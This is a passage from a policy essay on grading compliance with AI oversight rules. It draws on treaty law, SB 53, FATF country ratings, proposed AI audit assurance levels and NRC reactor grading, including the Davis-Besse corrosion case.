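Raponi, in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*, argues that law can do without coercive sanctions. Writing about international law, she thinks it more important that states and officials accept the rules as binding, and that impartial bodies have recognised authority to interpret and apply them. She puts interpretation ahead of force because someone has to establish when a breach has occurred before anyone can properly enforce the rules. If she is right, the gate condition should require only the authority to find a breach, and the size of the fines is one of the things to grade afterwards. On this view, the accord most needs someone with the authority to say what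 it requires, and penalties could come later.

This seems right, though a finding against a company may not be enough to make it comply when it has a release date and a rival two weeks behind. Gate conditions are also of limited use. Legal systems rarely fail Fuller's requirements completely, and oversight regimes will probably rarely fail the gate conditions completely, since nearly any government can provide an address for reports and an official to open them. A regime that meets the conditions might have forty engineers reading the reports or one part-time clerk, and only a graded assessment would distinguish the two.

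### Treaties as a closer comparison

International law looks more like AI oversight than domestic law does. Its subjects are relatively few, they consent to many of the rules, and no government has authority over them. Adams thinks it counts as law but has a weaker basis than national systems, because states don't have to answer to any court and so it depends much more on obedience.

Chayes and Chayes argued that a treaty regime needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, rather than strict compliance. They compared treaties with speed limits. Traffic on American interstate highways averaged perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, the police rarely stopped drivers within that margin, and most communities seemed comfortable with this. The practical problem was keeping speeding within bounds. What counts as acceptable varies with the treaty, the conduct and the time, and the standard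 tends to be stricter where states rely heavily on one another's compliance. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

But high stakes don't always lead to strictness. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviets built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border, pointing northeast over Siberia. They said for years that it tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. According to Chayes and Chayes, this was because one badly placed radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system.

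In the case of ivory, countries refused to accept a lawful opt-out, even though a flagrant breach had been tolerated elsewhere. In the late 1980s the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned all commercial trade in ivory. The convention let any country opt out of the ban, so Japan, a major trader, could have kept importing ivory without breaking a rule. That would have left little of the ban, and the United States and a group of European countries pressed Japan until it agreed to join.

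A compliance score for voluntary AI commitments covers only the companies that signed. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. A leading developer that stays out of such an agreement may damage it more than a signatory that misses a deadline, but the average score would not show this.

The treaty record is also useful on reporting. States are generally bad at filing the reports that treaties require, and other states tend to excuse the lapse as technical because the reports are not central to the agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was an exception. It could not function without accurate figures, so the parties and the secretariat worked hard to fill the gaps, with some success. The American AI laws resemble the Montreal Protocol because they mostly require disclosure,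 which makes a missing report a breach of a central obligation.

An economist would set the acceptable level of compliance by increasing spending on enforcement until the last dollar bought only a dollar's worth of benefit. Chayes and Chayes reply that nobody can quantify the costs or the benefits, so the choice is political and reflects the interests of whoever takes part in it. This is more troubling for AI than for arms control, because governments that tolerated Krasnoyarsk were accepting a risk to their own countries. If a regulator and eight firms settle into a routine of late reports with little detail because it suits them all, most of the people at risk have had no part in the decision.

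Full compliance can be worthless too. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept within quotas so high that the whale population crashed. High compliance may also just mean that a treaty required little that its members weren't already doing.

The comparison with treaties is also limited, because firms are not sovereign. California can get a binding court judgment against a developer, but nobody could get one against the Soviet Union. Treaties are therefore a better guide to the accord, and to the decision whether to sign the EU's Code, than to SB 53.

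### When someone needs a yes or a no

Some legal decisions must be yes or no even when the test is a matter of degree. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own rules on reporting incidents. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Substantial equivalence is a matter of degree, but the office can't partly designate a standard. Once it designates one, a developer that declares its intent to follow that standard counts as complying with the state's rules. If the standard stops meeting the test, the office must revoke the designation.

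Once a firm uses the exemption, compliance is again a matter of degree. The firm complies with California's rules only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, and falling short violates state law.

The test for designation is how strict the federal document's requirements are, not whether anyone follows them, so a strict federal rule that every firm ignored could pass. (The accord would probably not qualify, because none of its four layers requires reporting incidents to anyone outside the company.) A legislature that wanted the exemption to depend on working oversight would have to add a test of whether the oversight works in practice.

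Pledges raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company promises not to release models above a certain capability level until "independent oversight of all large developers is in place". Two years later, the law requires yearly audits, and an agency receives them and can impose fines. Six of the eight large developers have been audited, the seventh is late, and the eighth is fighting the law in court. The company has a model ready and would like to treat its condition as met. The condition is only partly met, but the company must either release the model or hold it back.

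A graded scale can still supply the verdict if someone sets a threshold beforehand. The pledge could have defined oversight as in place when a public body receives the audits and has power to act on them, and at least seven of the eight developers have completed an audit in the past twelve months. The first part is a gate condition, and the second is a threshold on a scale. On these facts, the company would have to wait for one more audit.

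No fact about oversight makes seven the right number, so the drafters can only stipulate it, as Green said of indeterminate concepts. But it matters a good deal whether they do so before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. Legislatures often draw lines like this. A developer doesn't change when its revenue passes $500 million, but SB 53 adds most of its demanding duties at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who think training compute is a bad trigger for regulation, accept that using a proxy is not wrong in itself.

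The threshold for answering yes should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability, given the scores, that oversight works well enough for the purpose at hand. Let *A* be the harm from answering yes when it doesn't, and *B* the harm from answering no when it does. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* for a yes and *pB* for a no, so yes is the better answer when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If a mistaken yes is nine times as harmful as a mistaken no, *p* has to exceed 90%. If they are equally harmful, *p* only has to exceed 50%.

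The same regime can therefore count as "in place" for one purpose but not for another. A mistaken exemption from duplicate paperwork might deprive the state of a few reports, but a mistaken release could do far more harm, so the pledge needs a higher threshold.

A regime that stays near its threshold will keep crossing it, and firms can't rebuild their reporting systems every time it does. One remedy is to set a lower threshold for leaving than for entering. Oversight might take effect at seven audits and lapse only when the number falls below six. California's exemption has no such gap, since the office applies the same requirements to designating a federal rule and to revoking the designation.

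A threshold for oversight would also tempt firms to do just enough to meet it, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just under any computing threshold. If seven audits are enough, one firm can go without, and it may well be the firm with the most to hide. The drafters of a pledge could deal with this by making an audit of the developer with the most capable model a gate condition, so that no number of other audits would make up for its absence.

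## How to score one firm and combine scores across firms

A threshold of seven audits is easy to apply because a developer either has an audit or doesn't. Most duties are harder to count, and each firm owes several at once. A compliance score summarizes how well a firm meets all of them as one number or ordered category. To build one, an assessor lists the duties, decides what evidence earns each level, scores each duty, weights the duties, combines the scores, and states how confident they are in the result. Two assessors can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about a firm because they chose different evidence, weights or rules for combining scores.

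### Scoring one duty at a time

A hypothetical developer has five duties. It must publish a safety framework and review it every year, publish a risk report with each new model, report serious incidents, keep its model weights secure, and run a channel through which employees can report dangers without risking their jobs. The assessor picks a period, such as a calendar year, and works out how often each duty fell due in that period.

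The assessor should settle the evidence levels before looking at the firm, since it is tempting to adjust them afterwards to fit a result that feels right. For incident reports the level can be a simple share. This firm had four incidents that the assessor knows of and reported two of them properly, so it scores 0.5. (Incidents that nobody outside the firm knows about are a separate problem.)

Security has nothing to count, so the assessor has to describe what each score means. A score of 1.0 might mean that outside testers spent a month trying to copy the weights and failed, and 0.5 that they got into the company's network but didn't reach the weights. A score of 0.2 might mean that they copied one model's weights but the company noticed within a day, and 0 that they copied the weights and nobody noticed. Our firm scores 0.2. The descriptions are based on what happened when somebody tested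 the defences, because if they were based on whether the firm had a security policy, it could earn full marks with a well-written document.

Some duties never fall due. For example, a firm that released no new model owed no risk report. The fair way to score the firm is to drop that duty and scale up the other weights until they add up to 1, because awarding full marks for it would reward the firm for doing nothing.

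The assessor should treat a refusal to hand over evidence differently. If the assessor drops the security duty because the firm won't let testers in, this firm's overall score rises from 0.61 to about 0.75, on the weights below. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. That seems right here, though the assessor should record that the low score comes from a refusal, not a failed test.

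The weights are the assessor's judgement of how much each duty matters:

| Duty | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Risk report | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Incident reports | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Security of model weights | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Whistleblower channel | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Moving 0.10 of weight from security to the framework would raise the total to 0.69, and the opposite move would lower it to 0.53, with no change in the firm's conduct. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore also publish the weights, and preferably the totals under a few other plausible sets of weights.

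### Ways of combining the scores

The total in the table is a weighted mean. With scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, it is

*M* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *M* is 0.61. Strength in one duty can fully offset weakness in another, at a fixed rate set by the weights. Incident reports have a weight of 0.30 and security 0.25, so a gain of 0.10 on reports makes up for a loss of 0.12 on security, however bad security already is. An assessor who wouldn't accept that trade shouldn't use this formula, at least for those two duties.

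The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and uses the weights as powers:

*G* = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ

For this firm, 1.0^0.15 × 0.8^0.20 × 0.5^0.30 × 0.2^0.25 × 1.0^0.10 is about 0.52. High scores can still offset a weak one, but the lower the weak score, the more the others must rise to make up for a further drop, and a zero on any duty makes the whole product zero. Suppose the firm can afford to raise either its risk report score or its security score by 0.2. On the weighted mean, the report would add 0.04 and security 0.05, so the firm might as well choose whichever is cheaper, which is probably the report. On the geometric mean, the report would add about 0.02 and security about 0.10.

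The geometric mean penalizes a single low score less than one might expect, though. If outsiders copied one of a firm's models and the firm scored 0.2 on security but perfectly on everything else, its combined score would be 0.67, which a hurried reader would take for a decent result.

The minimum is the firm's lowest score on any duty, here 0.2. It ignores the weights and doesn't allow a high score on one duty to offset a low score on another. This firm therefore gets the same overall score as one that scores 0.2 on all five duties. Even the least important duty can determine the overall score. If the firm had perfect security and perfect reports but its whistleblower channel scored 0.2, its overall score would still be 0.2.

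A gate condition sets a minimum score only for the duties the assessor chooses. With a gate of 0.5 on security, this firm fails whatever its mean. If a firm passes the gate, the assessor combines its scores in one of the other ways. High scores on other duties can therefore make up for weak security only once the firm has passed.

A second invented firm, which scores 0.6 on every duty, shows how much depends on the choice:

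| Method | First firm | Second firm | Can a strong duty offset a weak one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | Partly, and never a zero |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| Gate of 0.5 on security | Fails | Passes | Not below the gate |

A league table based on the weighted mean would put the first firm, whose model weights testers had copied, slightly ahead of the second, which was mediocre at everything. Every other method ranks the second firm higher.

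The right method depends on how failures cause harm. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public service well but leaves its stored model weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards, so the weaker barrier can account for most of the risk. Attackers choose where to attack, which is a good reason to score security by the minimum across its parts. For paperwork, where a single lapse rarely causes harm, the mean is adequate.

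For most purposes, then, it makes sense to set a gate on each of the few duties where one failure could be catastrophic, and to use a weighted mean for the rest. The assessor should still calculate the mean for a firm that fails a gate, because it shows whether the firm is improving. If our firm raised its security score to 0.45, it would still fail the gate, but its mean would rise to about 0.67. The assessor should also list the five separate scores alongside any total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own total.

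### Ten firms

Averaging across firms has the same fault as averaging across duties, and the stakes can be higher. Suppose ten developers must all apply certain safeguards. Nine each have a 1% chance of a serious breach during the year, and the tenth has a 20% chance. Average compliance is (9 × 99% + 80%) ÷ 10, or 97.1%. But if breaches are independent, the chance that all ten firms avoid one is 0.99^9 × 0.80, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance of at least one serious breach.

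The uneven spread explains little of this, because small risks also add up across equally careful firms. If each of the ten had a 2.9% chance of a breach, the average would be the same and the chance of at least one breach would still be about 25%.

The spread does matter to a regulator deciding where to send its staff. Bringing the worst firm down to 1% would cut the chance of at least one breach from 27% to under 10%, while making the other nine firms perfect would cut it only to 20%. But those nine well-behaved firms are probably the ones that answer the regulator's letters promptly and invite it to visit.

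Breaches may not be independent. The firms might all rely on the same flawed software, or a trick that defeats one firm's safeguards might defeat the others'. Even so, the chance of at least one breach must lie between 20%, the worst firm's chance, and 29%, the sum of all the firms' chances. Dependence has more effect on how many breaches happen together. If one shared flaw caused all the breaches at the nine safer firms, all nine could fail in the same week.

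These figures leave out the size of the harm. The expected harm is the sum of *p* × *h* over all the firms, where *p* is a firm's chance of a breach and *h* is the harm that breach would do. Suppose the tenth firm's model is weaker, so a breach there would do a tenth as much harm as a breach at any of the others. The nine careful firms then account for about 82% of the expected harm, and the regulator may be right to spend its time with them after all.

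A compliance score can't be used as *p*. The first firm's score of 0.61 doesn't mean it has a 39% chance of a breach, because the weights reflect somebody's view of what matters and the scores being combined mix shares with descriptions. To turn scores into probabilities, an assessor would need records of many firms' scores and whether each firm later had a breach. With so few frontier developers, those records will take a long time to build up. In the meantime, a summary of the whole industry could report how many firms fail each gate and name them.

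### Why grades are not numbers

All of this arithmetic assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. Many assessors instead use ordered categories, such as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant, which have a clear order but no defined distances between them.

Suppose one firm is largely compliant on two duties, and another is compliant on the first and partially compliant on the second. If the grades are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, both firms average 2. If an assessor thinks minor shortcomings hardly matter and sets the points at 10, 9, 3 and 0, the first firm averages 9 and the second 6.5. If the assessor values full compliance far above anything less and sets them at 10, 5, 4 and 0, the first firm averages 5 and the second 7. All three sets of points keep the grades in the same order, so that order is no reason to prefer one set, yet the ranking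 of the two firms depends entirely on which set is used.

Some comparisons don't depend on that choice. If one firm does at least as well as another on every duty and better on at least one, it scores higher under any set of points that gives better grades more points. Counting grades ("four of the ten firms are non-compliant on security") and checking them against a gate don't depend on the points either.

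The same doubt applies to our firm's 0.2 for security. The 0.5 for incident reports is a real share, two out of four, but the 0.2 is a number assigned to a description, and another assessor might have assigned 0.4. The weighted mean would then have been 0.66 and the geometric mean 0.62. The firm would still have failed the gate, which the assessor could have stated without a number, as a rule that testers must not reach the weights. The geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, even the worst firm scores 1, so the product never falls to zero.

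### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and its regional partner bodies cover 205 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, and countries review one another. FATF grades states rather than companies, but it has long graded partial compliance with a long list of duties without averaging the grades.

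FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* divides each assessment into two parts, technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors check whether a country has the laws, regulations and legal instruments that FATF's 40 Recommendations call for. For effectiveness, they judge whether those measures work, using 11 goals called immediate outcomes. FATF last amended the methodology in October 2026.

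Each half has its own four grades, which Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. On technical compliance, a country is compliant if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if it has minor ones, partially compliant if it has moderate ones and non-compliant if it has major ones. The effectiveness grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. A country gets "substantial" if it largely achieves the outcome and needs only moderate improvements, and "moderate" if it achieves the outcome to some extent but needs major improvements.

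For technical compliance, assessors start with the sub-criteria of each Recommendation, marking each one as met, mostly met, partly met or not met and explaining why. They count only measures that will be in force by the end of their visit to the country, so a bill still before parliament at that point does not count. They decide beforehand which risks matter most in that country and give those more weight, rather than using a fixed table of weights.

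The consequences come from a set of gates. FATF's procedures, in a version from before the current round of evaluations began, put a country into "enhanced follow-up", a closer form of monitoring, if any one of these is true:

- it is partially compliant on five or more Recommendations;
- it is non-compliant on at least one;
- it is partially compliant on any of six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as making money laundering a crime and reporting suspicious transactions;
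- its effectiveness is moderate on six or more of the 11 outcomes;
- its effectiveness is low on at least one.

FATF has since amended the procedures, so the exact numbers may have changed, but the recent results for Canada and the United States are consistent with the earlier ones.

On 1 December 2026, the United States received a high or substantial grade on nine of the 11 outcomes and was rated compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations, according to a Paraguayan newspaper report, ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). FATF's president called the American system solid, effective and in many respects a world leader. The country still went into enhanced follow-up because one low grade is enough to put it there, and its grade for transparency about who owns companies was low, as Pycraft notes in *FATF US evaluation 2026*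 (2026).

Canada received no high grades in its report, which came out two months earlier. It was rated substantial on six outcomes, moderate on five, and partially compliant on four Recommendations, none of them core. That put it in regular follow-up, where a country reports on its own progress and outside experts don't check its work on effectiveness. One more moderate or partially compliant grade would have put it under the stricter regime.

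Averaging the grades would have reversed the two countries' positions. If the effectiveness grades are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Canada averages about 1.55. The United States has nine grades worth at least 2 points each, so it averages at least about 1.64 even if the other two are worth 0. FATF watches the United States more closely because of one serious weakness, which is the result a gate is meant to produce. People can disagree about whether American shell companies are a bigger problem than Canada's five moderate grades, but with a gate they are at least arguing about shell companies rather than small differences between averages.

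Separate grades for rules and results are just as useful. Belgium had most of the right laws but had not yet got much out of them. It was rated compliant or largely compliant on 33 Recommendations, but only moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes, according to ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025).

The American record on company ownership is a longer example. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) graded the country's effectiveness low on this outcome alone. After Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the technical grade from non-compliant to largely compliant. But the rules that later implemented the act exempted companies formed in the United States, and American citizens and residents, from reporting their owners, and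 in 2026 the effectiveness grade was still low. Someone who looked only at the technical grade in 2024 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The United States was at least largely compliant with 32 FATF Recommendations in 2024 and 30 in 2026. FATF revises its standards and tests countries against the latest version, so here too the drop may reflect stricter standards rather than worse American law.

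FATF, like Kelsen and unlike Hart, counts the punishment of violations in a system's favour. TD Bank handled more than $400 million for a money-laundering network without reporting the suspicious activity in time, and paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. This was a grave breach by the bank, but FATF's report, as ABC Color describes it, cites the case among its examples of American enforcement. An assessor of AI oversight will also need to score the firm and the regulator separately, because a large fine lowers the firm's score and may raise the regulator's.

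An AI developer could similarly get two grades for each duty. Our invented firm scored 1.0 for its whistleblower channel because the channel exists and every employee knows about it. If nobody has used it, the assessor can't tell whether the firm has no dangers to report or its staff don't trust the channel. The effectiveness grade should stay open until somebody has interviewed the staff.

Two features of FATF's method would work badly for frontier AI. First, FATF's members adopt the final reports on one another, and frontier developers who graded their rivals would be tempted toward leniency or sabotage. Second, the process is slow. Assessors visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and the report appeared almost nine months later. A frontier developer may replace its main model in that time.

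### How confident the assessor is

A grade measures how well a firm complied, and confidence is how likely the grade is to be right. Readers easily confuse the two because a clean report from a careless auditor looks the same in a table as one from a thorough auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to keep confidence separate. Each level describes how deeply the auditors looked, and therefore what they could have missed:

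| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks and read selected internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with internal records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
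| AAL-3, high | Monitor all models and major decisions for years | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

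An assurance level describes how much confidence to place in an auditor's findings, whether or not they are favorable to the company. As the proposal points out, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a firm's safeguards are very poor. Conversely, an AAL-1 auditor might find no evidence after three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which would be a good result but not one to trust much.

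A clean report from a shallow audit can be weak evidence that a firm is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 firms hide a serious fault. A shallow audit finds the fault 30% of the time, a deep audit finds it 90% of the time, and neither ever reports a fault in a sound firm. The shallow audit clears 14 faulty firms along with the 80 sound ones, so about 15% of the firms it clears have a serious fault, compared with 20% of all firms before the audit. The deep audit clears only two faulty firms, so the figure is about 2%.

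Even a cheap audit can establish that a firm has failed. If testers copy a model's weights in the first week, the security failure is as certain as it would be after a three-year audit. The auditors may not know how many other failures there are, but one is enough for the firm to fail a security gate. A shallow audit is therefore more reliable when it fails a firm than when it passes one, and a regulator short of money could use shallow audits to decide which firms need a deeper look.

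The grade and the confidence should be published separately, because multiplying them into a single figure hides the difference between weak evidence and weak compliance. A firm that scores 0.9 on evidence the assessor trusts at 50% would come out at 0.45, and so would a firm that scores 0.5 on evidence the assessor trusts at 90%, even though the first firm needs a better audit and the second needs to comply better.

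Confidence also differs from duty to duty. Anyone can check whether our firm published its framework, but its security score depends on tests by one team in one month. Suppose the testers think the true security score could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The weighted mean then lies between about 0.59 and 0.71. That range is narrow, but the security range includes scores on both sides of the 0.5 gate, so the assessor can't yet say whether the firm passes or fails. Money for further testing should go to security, even though the results would hardly change the mean.

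Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can be accurate when it is made and misleading within weeks, because companies keep changing their models, filters and access rules. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. If our firm moved its model weights to a new data centre in March, its January security score would lapse, and the table should show a blank until somebody tested the new site.

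## Licensing, where a permit is held or not but its conditions can be kept in part

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a lorry or running a nuclear reactor. An assessor can leave a score blank, but on any given day a firm either has a licence or doesn't. Without one, the activity is unlawful however well the person does it. A licensed driver who speeds breaks a rule but still has a licence.

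A licence is either in force or not, but its holder can comply with its conditions to varying degrees. Most duties on AI developers are not attached to a licence. A Californian developer that files an incident report late has broken a rule, but no official gave it a licence to operate, so there is none to revoke.

### Three places where a licence holder can fall short

A company can hold a licence and still work outside its scope. Suppose an AI licence lets a company train models and test them in-house but not release them. If the company gives a model to fifty outside customers, its excellent in-house record doesn't help, because it has no licence for release. An assessor can measure how far the company strayed, and releasing a model to fifty customers is less serious than releasing it to five million, but that affects the punishment, not whether the company had permission.

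The scope of a licence is harder to settle for AI than for lorries because the product keeps changing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and argues for regulating the firm instead of the model. If a licence names a model, somebody has to decide after each update whether it still covers the updated model. A licence for the whole firm avoids that question, but it is so broad that nearly every failure becomes a breach of its conditions.

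An applicant may also meet only some of the requirements, and a regulator may respond with a provisional licence, which gives full permission to do less. A learner driver, for example, may drive with a supervisor beside her. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer that had passed its safety tests but not finished its security audit serve a thousand testers for six months. The application might be only 80% complete, but the permit would be fully valid for those testers and no one else. The danger is that a provisional licence renewed several times becomes, in effect, a full licence with lower requirements.

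A firm that breaks the conditions of its licence usually still has permission to operate until an official suspends or revokes the licence. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with licence holders in this position.

### How the United States grades its reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and has graded them since April 2000 under its Reactor Oversight Process. According to *Reactor Performance* (2024), the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's record of the results, NRC inspectors document the problems they find, and owners submit nearly two dozen performance indicators. These include unplanned power changes and the amount of cooling water that leaks from the reactor system.

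Each finding or indicator gets a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Any colour except green requires the NRC to carry out extra inspections, as the trade journal Power Magazine explains. The NRC then uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns of an "action matrix", which it updates every quarter:

| Column | Name | Who responds |
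|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | The operator, with routine ("baseline") NRC inspections |
| 2 | Regulatory response | The NRC's regional office, with extra inspections |
| 3 | Degraded performance | The regional office, with closer scrutiny |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone (a "cornerstone" is one of seven areas of safety) | NRC headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | NRC headquarters |

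The NRC's responses range from meetings with managers to orders to shut a plant down, according to its *Action Matrix* page. Most cases are near the mild end. An earlier edition of the *Action Matrix* shows that in 2017, one white indicator from the previous year put unit 2 of the Salem plant in column 2. This brought it one extra type of inspection. Unit 1 stayed in column 1.

Reactors can remain below column 1, the top column, for years without losing their licences. All three units at Palo Verde in Arizona spent more than four years of the system's first decade there, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The group still called Palo Verde a success for the grading system, because the indicators and findings had shown that performance was declining. It complained, however, that the NRC let reactors in general stay too long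 in the poorer columns.

A green grade doesn't excuse a breach either, because operators must correct every non-compliance, including those of very low significance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The colour determines how the NRC responds.

The NRC seldom acts against the licence itself. It can order a shutdown when a plant breaks its licence conditions and poses an undue risk. But according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the NRC ordinarily wouldn't suspend a licence over a failure unless the failure was wilful and the operator hadn't adequately corrected it. Some conditions require a shutdown without an NRC order. If operators find a leak in the pressure boundary, the barrier that holds in the reactor's cooling water, they must shut down within 36 hours, even if they have done nothing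 wrong.

The NRC decides how findings add up, and it changed the rules in January 2026. Several white inputs could previously combine to move a reactor from column 2 to column 3, but under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) they no longer do. White findings that operators identify themselves no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. This second change is meant to encourage operators to look for their own faults, which seems worthwhile. But two reactors with the same fault can now be in different columns depending on who noticed it. A plot of the columns over time may also show an improvement in 2026 that is due only to the rule changes.

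### Davis-Besse, where every grade was green

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed as a pressure barrier, and it had begun to bulge and crack. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

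GAO found that FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, received only green grades there from April 2000 until the corrosion was discovered. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had damaged safety margins.

The leakage indicator was unlikely to reveal the problem. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the indicator stayed green up to half a gallon. After a repair in 1999, Davis-Besse leaked between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, at least two and a half times its old rate of about 0.06 but still within the green range. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak responsible for the hole was only 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of the indicator's green limit.

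Leakage had earlier reached 0.8 gallons a minute, which would have been graded white if the new system had existed. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes that a white grade would have brought an inspection of the causes. Inspectors might still have stopped at the faulty valve, which caused most of that leakage.

People at the plant saw many other signs. FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. Rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel lid. The inspector didn't remember them, and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant anyway. The new system also limited inspection reports to issues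 of more than minor significance, so inspectors no longer reported the leakage, which was within the limits.

The plant's good reputation made this worse. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions, which helped keep the record clean. About two and a half years passed between inspections of the plant's programme for finding and fixing its own problems. A regulator that uses grades to decide where to look needs some thorough inspections that good grades can't reduce. The NRC is now cutting back on these. In 2026 it moved its team inspection of programmes like Davis-Besse's from every two years to every three and halved the team to two people, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency argues that the industry's safety record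 has improved greatly since 2000, and inspectors still work at every plant, but Davis-Besse also had a good record and resident inspectors.

Inspectors had made numerous green findings at Davis-Besse, but none concerned the leak or the control of boric acid. The NRC task force thought the agency had followed its guidance in grading the findings it had, but should have recorded other problems at the plant as findings too. Palo Verde shows that the colours can reflect decline, so the miss at Davis-Besse doesn't make them worthless. It does make green much weaker evidence than red, for the same reason that a shallow audit is more reliable when it fails a firm than when it passes one.

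### When a probable breach has to be enough

By the autumn of 2001 the NRC thought Davis-Besse was very probably breaking its licence conditions, which prohibited any leakage through the pressure boundary. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles and leaks. The NRC had asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March.

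The agency drafted a shutdown order, but believed it couldn't force the plant to close just because other plants had leaked. It wanted direct proof, which it could get only by closing the plant and inspecting it. It eventually agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February. FirstEnergy's concessions in return included lowering the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, a change an NRC official called "window dressing".

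The NRC estimated that the cracks raised the risk of core damage by about 1 in 18,500 a year. That is more than five times the increase at which it would generally refuse a licence change under its guidance. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion. NRC officials answered that the reactor would run for only seven more weeks.

GAO criticised the NRC for having no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, and recommended that it write some. The NRC disagreed, but GAO seems to have had the better argument. The NRC had to make a yes-or-no choice based on a probability, and one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Replacing the plant's power during a routine 42-day shutdown cost about $23 million, while a hole in the vessel lid could have led to a meltdown. With stakes like these, a probable breach should be enough to close a plant for inspection,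 and the regulator, like the drafters of a pledge, should set the threshold beforehand.

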